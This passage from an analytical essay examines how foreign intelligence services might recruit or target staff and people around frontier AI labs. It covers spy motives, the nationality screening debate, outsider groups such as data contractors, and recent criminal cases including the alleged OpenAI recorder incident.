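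Nobody can use the figures to identify future spies either, because many people have debts or grievances and never betray anyone. Charney and Irvin describe work by Carson Eoyang showing that screening for personal traits inevitably flags innocent people and misses some guilty ones. They also report on Project Slammer, in which US government researchers interviewed 30 imprisoned spies. Spies usually hadn't considered espionage until they were in a position of trust, so even a perfect interview when they were hired would have found little.

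### Money

High pay should give frontier labs some protection, since an engineer who has sold millions of dollars' worth of shares is unlikely to risk prison for a few hundred dollars. But it may protect them less than it seems to, because people judge their pay against their colleagues' pay and their own hopes. Ames said in a later interview that money mattered to him because of "what it said about me". A researcher who earns $1 million a year can feel like a failure beside someone with a far larger offer from Meta.

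Many people around AI labs aren't rich. Students, interns and contract workers may have some access or expect to gain it, and a well-paid employee can still have gambling debts or a failed investment.

An intelligence service can cheaply buy a relationship before the target has any secrets to sell, as happened with James Fondren, a retired Air Force lieutenant colonel. In the late 1990s, Fondren was trying to start a consulting business. His friend Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman working for a Chinese intelligence contact, found him a client. Fondren wrote 30 papers between 1997 and 2008 for $800 to $1,500 each, or at most $45,000 in total. In 2001 he took a job with US Pacific Command's Washington office and regained his Top Secret clearance, and some of his later papers contained classified information. Similarly, a doctoral student who writes harmless reports today could be working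 at a frontier lab in three years.

No public case shows an intelligence service paying an employee of a frontier lab for its secrets. The closest is the case of Linwei Ding, the convicted former Google engineer, who had an offer from a Chinese startup, but a job offer can appeal to ambition as much as to greed. Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026) covers the October 2026 case of an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a recording device. It quotes an anonymous expert on the Middle East, who told the Washington Post that nobody does this without getting paid, "not even for patriotism". The remark is a guess about this case, and the Montes case is enough to refute it as a general rule.

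### Ideology

Spies who act from conviction often say they were helping someone. "I thought I was helping the state of Israel without harming the United States," Kadish told the judge. *Why Spy?* (2017), another article in the CIA's journal, distinguishes spies who are mainly self-interested from the few who feel morally compelled to act. AI staff hold at least four kinds of belief that a recruiter might appeal to, but all four are much more likely to lead to lawful action than to espionage.

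One ideological motive is loyalty to a country. An engineer may not want their home country to fall behind, and can help it legally by teaching, investing or moving back. The accused OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, had said on a podcast that he and other Saudi professionals advised Saudi organisations, including the social insurance agency. Such advice is not spying. As of mid-October, prosecutors had not charged him with espionage, and his lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*).

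A recruiter can also lie about which country he works for. Kuo told Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, that his information would go to Taiwan, but it was going to Beijing. Someone who would never help China might talk freely to a supposed institute in a friendly country.

Another belief is that science should be open. A researcher who resents a publication ban may feel that explaining a method to a fellow scientist does no harm. But someone who wants knowledge to be public has little reason to give it secretly to one government, and could instead work for a university or a company that publishes its models.

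Fear about the risks of AI could conceivably lead someone to share secrets so that no country gains a monopoly. Theodore Hall, a young physicist on the Manhattan Project, gave atomic secrets to the Soviet Union and later said he had feared an American monopoly. The comparison is limited because many people who worry about AI want its development to slow down, and giving a rival state the methods would probably speed it up.

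The fourth belief is an objection to military work. A recruiter might pretend to share it, even though foreign governments also have military uses for AI. An employee who learned whom they were helping would have a strong reason to stop.

Dissent is not a sign of spying. People who sign petitions, resign in public or report wrongdoing to a regulator draw attention to themselves, which a spy usually tries to avoid. Montes won awards for her analysis, and Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who spied for the Soviet Union, came close to running MI6. A lab that investigated its critics would probably find no spies, and it would discourage other employees from raising concerns. Herbig includes press leakers because of laws on government secrets, which is not a reason to group a lab's whistleblowers with its spies.

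No public case involving AI lab staff clearly shows ideology as the motive. In the OpenAI case, prosecutors cited frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family to argue against bail, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), but contact alone doesn't establish why someone acted.

### Coercion

Coercion was not the main motive of any spy in Herbig's study who began after 1979. Herbig explains that two old forms of pressure had largely disappeared, because the Iron Curtain no longer trapped people's relatives in Eastern Europe and growing acceptance of homosexuality made it much less useful for blackmail.

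Intelligence services also have practical reasons to avoid threats. Burkett writes that CIA training discourages coercion because coerced agents are often angry and do only enough to escape punishment. This objection may apply less to AI, because a resentful source can still reveal an algorithmic secret in one conversation, and the recipient can test the method without trusting the source.

Threats to family abroad are the most serious concern. Reporters and human rights groups have documented Chinese police questioning or threatening the relatives of critics who live overseas. A government willing to do that to silence someone might also do it to obtain valuable technology. However, pressure on dissidents' families often serves as a public warning, whereas recruiting a spy requires secrecy, and a frightened engineer might go straight to the FBI.

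China's National Intelligence Law obliges citizens and organisations to support intelligence work. Two Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Mike Lee, cited it when they urged the US government to restrict Chinese nationals' access to national laboratories, according to *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS. The law would make it hard for someone living in China to refuse a request, but we can infer much less from it about how often the authorities make such requests of engineers in California, or how many agree.

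Immigration status can create pressure without any threat. A foreign service can't cancel an American work visa, but a visa holder who loses a job may need a new sponsor quickly, so an offer of sponsorship is a considerable favour. Visa holders may also be afraid to report an approach, because the report would draw official attention to their own foreign contacts.

Intelligence services may also use compromising relationships to recruit people, but an affair is not evidence of blackmail. Even when a service arranges the relationship, it may rely on affection. East Germany's "Romeo" agents courted lonely secretaries in West German organisations, and Charney and Irvin note that the secretaries often spied out of genuine attachment.

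There is no public case of a state coercing an AI lab employee into handing over secrets. A lack of public cases is weaker evidence against coercion than it would be against bribery, because victims of coercion may stay silent to protect their families.

### Ego

Ego alone seldom turns someone into a spy. In Herbig's most recent group of 67, only one person acted mainly for recognition, but it played some part for 18, compared with two of the 68 who began before 1980. Herbig counts private satisfaction as recognition, such as the pleasure of being an expert adviser to someone powerful.

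Bergersen had several of these motives. He was thinking about retirement and hoped to become a well-paid consultant. Kuo promised him a partnership in a defence firm, took him to restaurants and paid for his gambling in Las Vegas. Herbig lists money as Bergersen's main motive, followed by a wish to please his generous friend and the prospect of a better career.

AI researchers get similar offers from honest people all the time. A think tank asks for advice, a conference invites them to speak, or a journalist wants to understand their work. One more invitation may mean little to a famous researcher, but it could matter more to an engineer whose best work is secret. Someone who has spent a year fixing a training run and isn't named on any paper may enjoy talking to the first outsider who understands how hard it was.

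Burkett also puts the desire for revenge under ego. A lab can disappoint people by cancelling their project, giving their computing power to another team or promoting somebody else. But such disappointments are so common that an employer can learn almost nothing from them about who might become a spy.

No public AI case shows recruitment through flattery. *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alfozan had appeared on a podcast and been invited to speak at Stanford, but neither is unusual in Silicon Valley.

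### The dispute over nationality

American AI labs depend heavily on people from other countries. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. It also reports that 38% of the researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. These figures don't show how many are foreign citizens, because people change nationality and some Americans study abroad. The labs don't publish their own numbers.

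The OpenAI arrest prompted public debate about the risks of employing foreign staff. Palmer Luckey, who runs the weapons maker Anduril, and the investor Shaun Maguire argued that the industry should focus on hiring US citizens. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had already told a court in March that Anthropic's reliance on staff with ties to China was one of the department's concerns. Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team had called foreign hires a "national strategic asset" in April and asked that they be given a faster route to citizenship.

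Those who want restrictions have a reasonable argument that doesn't assume anyone is disloyal. An engineer with parents in Shanghai is exposed to pressure that a colleague with parents in Ohio isn't. Herbig's figures offer some support. Of the spies who began after 1990, 23 were naturalised citizens. They made up 34% of the total, far more than their share of the American population, and divided loyalties played a part for 17 of them.

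History News Network's *A Spy's Motivation*, reporting on an earlier version of Herbig's research, said that divided loyalty had been the main motive in about half of all cases since 1990. The share was 35% in her 2017 study, which had more cases, so the figure depends on which cases she includes. Her count also covers export violations and work as an unregistered foreign agent, which naturally involve people with foreign ties. Thirteen of the 30 recent spies with divided loyalties were born in the United States, and Herbig warns against attributing the increase to naturalised citizens alone. The study excludes foreign nationals, although most of the proposed restrictions would affect them.

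Even if a group does carry a higher risk, concentrating on it can miss most of the danger. Suppose a lab has 2,000 employees, including 200 from one rival country, and that four people on the staff would help a foreign service. Suppose also that employees from that country are five times as likely as the others to be among the four. The expected number from that country is

4 × (200 × 5) / (200 × 5 + 1,800) ≈ 1.4

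If the lab investigated only those 200 people, it would miss about 2.6 of the four, and more than 99% of those it investigated would be innocent. These figures depend on the invented ratio. If employees from the rival country were nine times as likely to help, they would account for half the danger, but 99% of them would still be innocent.

Foreign services can also get around screening by national origin by recruiting people who pass it. Kuo, who came from Taiwan, had no access to secrets himself and got them from Fondren and Bergersen, both American military veterans. In 2019 prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees, an American citizen and a Saudi, with using their access to spy on critics of the Saudi government, according to WVTF's *DOJ Charges 2 Former Twitter Employees With Spying For Saudi Arabia* (2019).

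The US has already tried concentrating on one country. The Justice Department launched its China Initiative in November 2018 to combat economic espionage and trade secret theft. It had some clear successes, such as convicting Xiaorong You of stealing coating formulas. But many of its cases against academics were about undisclosed Chinese funding or appointments rather than stolen secrets. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022.

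The department ended the programme the following month. Matthew Olsen, who ran its national security division, defended the prosecutors' motives but said that grouping cases under that name had contributed to a harmful perception of bias against people with ties to China. The fear extended beyond prosecution. In 2019 the South China Morning Post reported that universities had removed some Chinese-American professors over allegedly undisclosed links, and that some Chinese scholars had lost their visas without explanation.

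Driving people away can transfer technology. The Federation of American Scientists notes that a researcher who loses government funding over past affiliations still has the idea and has a reason to seek money elsewhere. It concludes that exclusion followed by the loss of a visa makes hostile states more likely to acquire both the person and the technology. This should apply strongly to AI labs, because an engineer who has to leave the country takes any algorithmic secrets they remember. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, calls exclusion by nationality "strategic self-harm" and prefers narrow safeguards for clearly sensitive work.

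Broad restrictions can be disruptive. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Just Security recommends basing decisions on a person's contacts and conduct, with closer checks for the few people who can reach the most sensitive material. That seems fairer than using nationality, and it should catch more cases, because it would also cover an American employee with an undisclosed foreign client.

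Treating employees with suspicion because of where they come from would also make coercion easier. An engineer whose parents have been visited by the police needs to be able to tell the lab's security team without risking their job or visa. If colleagues from the same country have already lost access because of their passports, the engineer has good reason to keep quiet, and the coercion can continue.

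## Startups, university labs, policy researchers and data contractors

An engineer at a frontier lab who is pressured by a foreign government can go to a security team, but a doctoral student, an early startup employee or someone who rates chatbot answers from home may have nobody obvious to tell. Some of these people know a good deal about what the frontier labs are doing, so an intelligence service might reasonably try them first.

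The comparison below is a rough judgement, because protection varies a lot within each group.

| Group | What it may know about frontier work | Usual protection | Pretext that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| University labs | Unpublished results, and methods learned on internships or joint projects | A campus office that mostly deals with grants and export rules | A fellow student, or a request to collaborate |
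| Startups | Their own methods, and sometimes what a lab's unreleased models can do | Confidentiality agreements and whatever the founders have had time to set up | An investor, a pitch contest or a partner |
| Policy researchers | Draft rules, and what officials and labs say in private | The ordinary office security of a think tank, university or law firm | An advisory panel, or a request for comments |
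| Data contractors | What several labs are training their models to do next | Confidentiality agreements and code names, with a large remote workforce | Paid work for an unnamed AI client |

### University labs

*Uncovering Chinese Academic Espionage at Stanford*, published in May 2025 by the student newspaper The Stanford Review, describes the best-known campus case, in which a man calling himself Charles Chen contacted several Stanford students on social media while posing as a student there. One of them, whom the paper calls Anna, was doing sensitive research on China. Chen first asked her about networking, then whether she spoke Mandarin. He sent her videos of Americans who had become famous in China and offered to pay for a trip to Beijing, with a screenshot of a bank balance to prove he could afford it. He knew things about her that she had never told him, and he wanted her to talk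 only on the Chinese version of WeChat.

Anna went to the authorities. According to the newspaper, they found that Chen had no connection with Stanford and had posed as a student there for years, slightly changing his name and approaching mostly women who studied China. Stanford University's *Statement in response to Stanford Review article* (2025) confirmed only that the university was looking into the reports and had contacted federal law enforcement. The university added that it does no classified or secret research, and that people should distinguish the Chinese Communist Party from Chinese and Chinese-American students and staff.

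It is less certain whom Chen worked for. The article opens by calling him an agent of the party, but it bases this on unnamed China experts who had helped Anna and thought he was *likely* an agent of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Anonymous interviews also support the article's larger claims, including that some Chinese students report to handlers and that China collects extensively from Stanford's work on AI and robotics. The Stanford Review spoke to more than a dozen people and says it looked for corroboration. Fear of retaliation is a good reason to stay anonymous, but anonymity leaves readers unable to check the claims.

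The one criminal case the article names is weaker evidence than it seems. In 2020, prosecutors charged Chen Song, a visiting researcher, with hiding ties to the Chinese military in order to get a visa. They did not charge her with espionage, and they dropped the case in 2021.

Elsa Johnson, who wrote the investigation with a fellow student, has since come forward as a named witness. She was among the people Chen had contacted, which the original article hadn't mentioned, according to Roberts (2025) in *‘Prime Target’*, a report for a conservative news site. Johnson testified to the House education committee on 26 March 2026 that Chen first wrote to her on Instagram in her first year. IBTimes UK's *Chinese Spies 'Targeted US College Women For Years'* reports her allegation that he had approached at least ten women since 2020. She also said the FBI had told her China was watching her and her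 family, but the bureau has made no public statement on the specifics, according to IBTimes UK's *Stanford Student Claims Chinese Communist Party Spies Targeted Her*.

Johnson's testimony makes it more credible that someone spent years cultivating Stanford students under a false identity, but it provides little evidence about AI. The women studied China, and Chen reportedly asked Anna for a visit and a private channel, not research data. An intelligence service interested in critics of Beijing or future American officials would have had just as much reason to write to them as one interested in AI.

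NCSC's August 2025 bulletin *Safeguarding Academia* explains that foreign intelligence services recruit some students who have no secrets yet, in the hope that they will later get government jobs. Cuba recruited Victor Rocha between Yale and graduate school, and he went on to become the US ambassador to Bolivia. He worked for Cuba for more than four decades and received a 15-year prison sentence in 2024. China's Ministry of State Security recruited Ji Chaoqun before he left to study in the United States, then had him collect information on American aerospace engineers it might recruit. A doctoral student in machine learning might become useful sooner, by taking a summer internship at a frontier lab.

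Many of the pretexts that NCSC lists are part of normal academic life, including requests for papers, peer reviews, conference invitations and short consulting jobs. In one case, an aerospace professor in Michigan agreed to supervise a Chinese student who claimed to come from a civilian institution but belonged to a college for military officers. The professor said she had pressured him for sensitive information about his work. He could hardly have treated her interest in his research as a warning sign, because supervisors want students who are interested in their work.

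None of the bulletin's cases involves AI, and one gives reason to doubt that spies need to befriend academics. In that case, American prosecutors charged nine Iranians in 2018 with hacking into 144 US universities and 176 abroad. According to the indictment, they used phishing to compromise 8,000 accounts and took 31.5 terabytes of data.

University labs probably know relatively little about frontier training, and much of what they know will soon be published. They also lack the chips to discover methods that help only in very large training runs. The exceptions are people who move between a university and a frontier lab, such as a professor who spends two days a week at the lab or a student just back from an internship.

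### Startups

An engineer at a large lab can ignore a stranger's message without losing anything. A founder who ignores strangers will struggle to raise money.

Suppose a six-person startup has found a way to train AI agents with 40% less computing power, and an investor the team has never met asks for a meeting. The first conversation needs only a slide deck. If it goes well, the investor will ask for a demonstration, then a call between the startup's best engineer and a technical adviser. The adviser asks what the method was compared against, which parts of it matter most and what the team tried before. Serious investors have to ask such questions because many startups exaggerate. By the end, the adviser may understand the method well enough to rebuild it. The investor can then say that the company isn't a good fit for the fund, which is unlikely to seem suspicious because most investors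 turn most founders down.

Investors also want to know why a startup will do better than the frontier lab its founder recently left, and the most convincing answer uses inside knowledge to compare the two. The founder can freely explain the startup's own method, but the lab's unpublished results still belong to the lab.

Pitch contests collect this kind of information from many companies at once. Entrants submit plans, often sorted by technology, to a panel of judges. The Chinese city of Shenzhen backs an international innovation contest that has held qualifying rounds abroad, and encourages winners to set up in the city. This is ordinary economic policy, similar to what cities elsewhere do. But a founder who enters any contest should assume that the organisers and sponsors will keep the plan, whether or not it wins.

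Partnership offers can extract more information because the two companies start working together. In a July 2022 speech, Ken McCallum, then head of MI5, described the case of Smith's Harlow, a British precision engineering firm. It made a deal with a Chinese company called Futures Aerospace, which paid £3 million for quality control procedures and training courses. After Smith's Harlow had shared more of its know-how, Futures Aerospace abandoned the deal. Smith's Harlow went into administration in 2020. It was neither a startup nor an AI company, and the public account doesn't show that an intelligence service was behind the offer. But the same approach would work on a software company, and faster, because an engineer can explain some AI methods in an afternoon.

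A startup that tests unreleased models for a frontier lab, or supplies it with training software, may know what the next model can do and roughly when it will appear. Startups that just build on a public model, such as one selling a scheduling app, know no more about the lab than its other customers do.

### Policy researchers

The most detailed public evidence of suspected spies approaching people who work on AI concerns policy experts. It comes from *Hallucinating Credibility*, an investigation of real email attacks, which the security company Proofpoint released on 1 October 2026. Proofpoint tracks hacking groups by their tools, servers and choice of targets, and on that basis attributes the emails to a China-aligned group it calls TA419.

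The group impersonated real people. In February 2026 it posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an analyst at an American think tank for feedback on the military use of Claude, then a subject of public argument. The second campaign began on 8 July, according to *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (Markovic, 2026). Its emails impersonated Lynne Parker, a former senior official in the White House science office, and later Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist. They invited experts to join an AI policy committee that didn't exist, or to contribute to a Senate report on AI export controls.

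The first emails contained no malicious link and seemed designed to start a conversation and build trust, according to *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* (Otto, 2026). Only people who replied received a link, supposedly to more information. It led to a fake Microsoft sign-in page, which passed whatever the victim typed to the real Microsoft and let the attackers keep the resulting access. A one-time code sent to the victim's phone did not prevent this, because the victim typed it into the fake page too.

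The aim was therefore to steal logins. The hackers needed the target to trust them only long enough to answer one email and open a document, and nothing public suggests that they wanted to recruit anyone. Their approach still began almost exactly as an online cultivation does. A recipient who had read the official warnings about consultancies and white papers would have been right to be suspicious, but would have suspected recruitment rather than theft.

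The operation was also small, with fewer than ten targets according to *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026). Reuters identified one of them as Alex Engler, a former White House official who now runs a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Otto notes that the report doesn't specify whether the hackers got into any account and doesn't directly link them to the Chinese government, which has repeatedly denied hacking. There is good evidence that the hackers contacted people and profiled them enough to choose a believable name and topic, but no public evidence that they obtained any secrets.

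Stan reports that Proofpoint inferred from the choice of targets that the group wanted to know how the United States makes policy rather than to steal technology. That is plausible, because a think-tank analyst is unlikely to know an algorithmic secret but may have a draft of next year's chip export rules, which would be useful to a government trying to buy chips. The analyst's mailbox could also contain candid messages from lab staff. Anyone who controls the account can write to those staff as a person they already know, which is a far better pretext than claiming to be from a consultancy they have never dealt with.

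In a similar, earlier campaign in July and August 2025, a different China-aligned group posed as the chair of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (The Hacker News, 2025). The group mostly targeted specialists in US–China relations, trade and economic policy.

Someone has also approached staff of the House Select Committee on the CCP. The supposed consultant who reportedly offered an aide $10,000 called himself Chris Chen and first got in touch last winter. His approach looks more like recruitment than the hacking does, because he needed the aide to keep answering, while the hackers would have had little use for an expert once they had the password. In a statement published by the committee, its chairman, John Moolenaar, said that China often uses harmless-looking inquiries to get sensitive information from congressional staff.

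### Data contractors

Data contractors supply many of the tasks used to train models with reinforcement learning. Their workers also compare a model's answers and write the checks used to determine whether it has completed a task.

The material that data contractors work with reveals what a lab wants. Instructions describe what a good answer looks like, often by pointing out what the current model gets wrong. Tests show which skills the lab is measuring. A worker who rates answers may be reading the output of an unannounced model.

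Suppose a lab orders 3,000 tasks in which an AI agent prepares company tax returns, and rejects any task that its current model can do. A worker who sees the order learns that the lab is interested in tax accounting and can guess from the deadline when it hopes to train the next version. In March, the lab accepts 80 of the worker's first 100 tasks. In June, after switching to a newer model, it accepts only 30 of 100 tasks that are about as hard. The worker now knows, before the lab's customers do, that the model's success rate on these tasks has risen from 20% to 70%, but has learned nothing about the training method that produced the improvement.

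AI labs treat the information that data contractors hold about their work as valuable. In June 2025 Meta agreed to buy 49% of Scale AI, then one of the largest data contractors. Reuters reported that Google, Scale's biggest customer, planned to move its work elsewhere, and that AI companies worried about exposing their research priorities to a rival through Scale. Meta's planned stake in a company that saw their orders was enough to worry them, even though nothing had been stolen.

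Three exposures in 2025 and 2026 show how such information gets out:

- Business Insider found in June 2025 that Scale kept thousands of pages of project documents in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. They covered work for Google, Meta and xAI, and some of Google's instructions carried the label "confidential". Other files listed workers' private email addresses and details of their pay. The reporters found no sign of a breach, and Scale turned off public sharing.
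- In September 2025 Scale sued its competitor Mercor and a former Scale employee, alleging that the employee had taken more than 100 confidential documents about customers. Mercor said it had no interest in Scale's trade secrets. This was a dispute between two companies over business.
- In spring 2026 Mercor confirmed that it was one of many companies affected by the compromise of LiteLLM, a free tool that connects software to AI models. An extortion group claimed to have Mercor's data, and Meta paused its work with the company while it investigated.

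No intelligence service is known to have been involved in any of the three cases, but the first is the most relevant to cultivation. A stranger who opened those files could have learned which project a worker was on, how to reach them privately and whether they were arguing with Scale about money. A recruiter would otherwise need several conversations to find that out.

Data work also gives intelligence services a convenient pretext, because legitimate contractors advertise for physicists, lawyers and programmers to do paid remote work for an AI company they often don't name. The first assignment might be to write ten difficult exam questions, which reveals no secrets. An applicant can check that the contractor exists, but can't easily find out who will receive the questions or why.

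Labs try to limit what workers know by using code names and splitting up projects. Some of Scale's workers told Business Insider that they could identify the client anyway. Hiding more would lower the quality of the work, since people who don't know what a task is for tend to write worse tasks.

### Is the easier target worth the trouble?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still object that people outside the labs are easier to reach because they know less. An intelligence service that wants a training method won't find it in a tax accountant's instructions or a think tank's draft report, however many it collects.

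The objection is right about the most valuable secrets. It is weaker as an argument about where a service would spend its time, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a lab researcher knows a method worth seven months of progress, and a contractor's project documents are worth one month. Cultivating the researcher takes 26 weeks and works once in 100 attempts. Approaching the contractor takes two weeks. The expected gain from the researcher, per week of effort, is

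0.01 × 7 / 26 ≈ 0.0027 months

The contractor gives the same return if the approach works with probability *p*, where

*p* × 1 / 2 = 0.0027, so *p* ≈ 0.5%

In this example, the contractor would be as good a use of an officer's time as the researcher even if the contractor were only half as likely to talk. That advantage shrinks quickly, though, because a second contractor on the same project will mostly repeat what the first one said. The advantage also matters less to a service that lets a language model handle the early conversations, since the officer's time is then no longer the main constraint. A government that badly wants the method will keep trying the researcher anyway.

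Outsiders may be more useful as a way into a lab. A student can later join one, a policy expert's account can be used to send its staff a convincing email, and a contractor can describe the people who manage the project. This first step is easy, but in each case the service would still have to win over or deceive somebody inside the lab.

Two reports suggest that hackers and spies also target the labs directly. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) reported that a Chinese-speaking group had sent malware to fewer than ten people connected with a leading American AI organisation, which Proofpoint did not name. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reported that former officials warned a House Intelligence Committee hearing on 21 July 2026 that spies were targeting AI labs and that US agencies had not kept pace with China's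 efforts to steal technology. Neither report shows how often such attempts succeed, so they can't establish whether the labs are harder to get into than the organisations around them. They do suggest that better security has not deterred attackers from trying.

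## Criminal cases involving AI company staff

A criminal case can be better evidence than a warning or a news report because prosecutors have to name a defendant and a crime, and the defence can respond. Three recent American prosecutions are especially relevant. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer, of hiding a recorder at OpenAI, and Igor D'iu of spying on technology workers for Russia. The third defendant, former Google engineer Linwei Ding, is the only one who has had a trial.

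Prosecutors need only probable cause to charge someone, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed the crime, whereas a jury must be sure beyond reasonable doubt to convict. Prosecutors can make further claims when they ask a judge to detain a defendant before trial, and the usual rules of evidence don't apply at that hearing. Most of the public information about Alfozan's Saudi contacts comes from a filing seeking his detention.

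### Abdulrahman Alfozan

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Somebody had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier, and its contents were encrypted, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The FBI arrested Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, on 9 October. He had joined OpenAI in July 2025 after working at Meta, according to his LinkedIn profile, cited in *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (Combs, 2026).

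According to the complaint, security cameras showed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. Those meetings often covered unpublished research, product plans, commercial relationships and dealings with government. If the allegation is true, he was seeking information that his job didn't give him. A collector who judged staff only by their job titles would have underestimated what Alfozan could obtain.

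Prosecutors charged Alfozan with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. The crime is the secret recording, so prosecutors don't have to prove that the conversations contained trade secrets or that he meant to give them to anyone. Al-Monitor noted that the complaint doesn't allege spying. Officials still presented the arrest as a national security matter, and the FBI's director, Kash Patel, called protecting such technology one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities.

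The alleged Saudi connection became public on 18 October, when prosecutors filed a memo arguing that Alfozan should stay in jail. According to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026), the memo makes these claims:

- Alfozan exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026, most recently on 5 October.
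- The royal told him about a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia and repeatedly tried to get him to join it. In May 2026 the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the US did. Alfozan replied "100", which prosecutors read as agreement.
- When the royal asked when he planned to leave OpenAI, he said he would stay until his stock vested.
- A note called "Riyadh tasks", last edited on 13 September, included finding an apartment, finding a job for his wife and getting a Saudi passport for his son.
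- He was due to fly to Saudi Arabia on 12 October for parental leave, on a one-way ticket.

After the arrest, Alfozan's wife and infant son flew to Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors allege that a Saudi military official bought their business-class tickets, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. Governments sometimes help the families of citizens arrested abroad, though it seems odd for a military official to arrange it. Even if the allegation is true, it doesn't show that anyone in the Saudi government knew about the recorder before the arrest.

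According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), a summary of CNBC reporting, prosecutors later said they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer. They said these included dozens of recordings made at OpenAI throughout September, many of which captured discussions of possible trade secrets. The recorder behind the television had been there only since about 28 September, so recordings from earlier in the month must have come from another device, or from the same one in an earlier position.

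Prosecutors also say that Alfozan uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. After the arrest, OpenAI had said it had no indications that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That statement could still be correct, because it didn't cover other confidential files or what people said in meetings. A month of executives' conversations could be valuable to a competitor even without any code.

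The defence answered the espionage theory in a November motion for Alfozan's release, saying prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defence wrongly presumed the investigation was complete, and that Alfozan's resources and Saudi ties still made him likely to flee.

On 24 November Judge Alex Tse, who had refused bail in October, agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. Tse cited insufficient evidence that Alfozan was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reported that Alfozan had to provide $500,000 and that three old friends guaranteed the rest. The ruling is a setback for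 the espionage theory but doesn't decide whether Alfozan planted the recorder. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

### Did anyone recruit Alfozan?

Prosecutors say that the royal tried to "recruit" Alfozan by offering him jobs. The reported allegations don't include any request from the royal for recordings or secrets. In their October filing, prosecutors said that Alfozan might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both.

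If somebody did recruit him as a source, it isn't clear when. Messages "throughout 2025" would have started before he joined OpenAI that July. He could have arrived already willing to help, in which case warning him about false recruiters would have achieved nothing. Or someone could have asked for his help after he started, which would be closer to the official accounts of cultivation.

He could also have acted on his own initiative, as most of the recent spies in Herbig's study did. An engineer planning to move to Riyadh might want to arrive with something valuable, even if his future employer hadn't asked for it. That would make his case more like an ordinary theft of trade secrets than a recruitment.

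The royal's messages don't fit a classic recruitment well. An intelligence service with a source inside OpenAI would normally want him to stay there, but the royal kept asking when he would leave. Many engineers would give an impatient employer the same answer Alfozan gave about his stock. He also had business reasons to know prominent Saudis, since CNBC described him as a venture partner at a Saudi investment firm that lists a prince as another partner. CNBC didn't report any accusation against the prince.

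The royal's messages to Alfozan are still the closest thing to online cultivation in the three cases. They continued for many months, appealed to his loyalty to his country, and came from someone who wanted something from him. But the royal doesn't seem to have hidden their identity or used a pretext, and asking a fellow citizen to come home and work on AI is legal. The messages would count as cultivation only if the royal also wanted OpenAI's information or hoped to make Alfozan a source, and prosecutors haven't shown either.

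The case offers fairly good evidence of contact, if prosecutors have described the messages accurately, but weak evidence of recruitment. A file on a laptop or in a Dropbox account doesn't show that anyone else received it.

### Igor D'iu

D'iu, a 25-year-old Russian, allegedly spied on technology workers, whom prosecutors don't accuse of anything. The Justice Department announced the charges against him on 18 November 2026, according to The Insider's *Russian national arrested in California over surveillance of Palantir employees* (2026). He faces two counts of acting or conspiring to act as a Russian agent, one of interstate stalking and one of identity document fraud.

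The indictment doesn't name the company but describes it as a large, publicly traded technology and defence business whose software Ukraine uses in its war with Russia. Reporters understand it to be Palantir, which sells data analysis software, including AI tools. Palantir isn't a frontier AI lab, so the case is evidence about the wider industry.

D'iu's handlers sent him "target packages" on particular employees, including an executive, according to *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026). The packages listed relatives, careers and home addresses, and assessed each person's "strengths and weaknesses". Investigators also found a notebook with ten addresses, at least five of them employees' homes, according to the Ukrainian report *США обвинувачили Ігоря Д’ю у шпигунстві проти Palantir* (h.ua, 2026).

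D'iu's alleged tasks were mostly physical. He checked who lived at some of the addresses by posing as a food delivery driver, and photographed employees' laptop screens at cafés near the office. He also carried equipment that his handlers could operate remotely to collect data from staff nearby. The filings don't show whether the handlers obtained any data.

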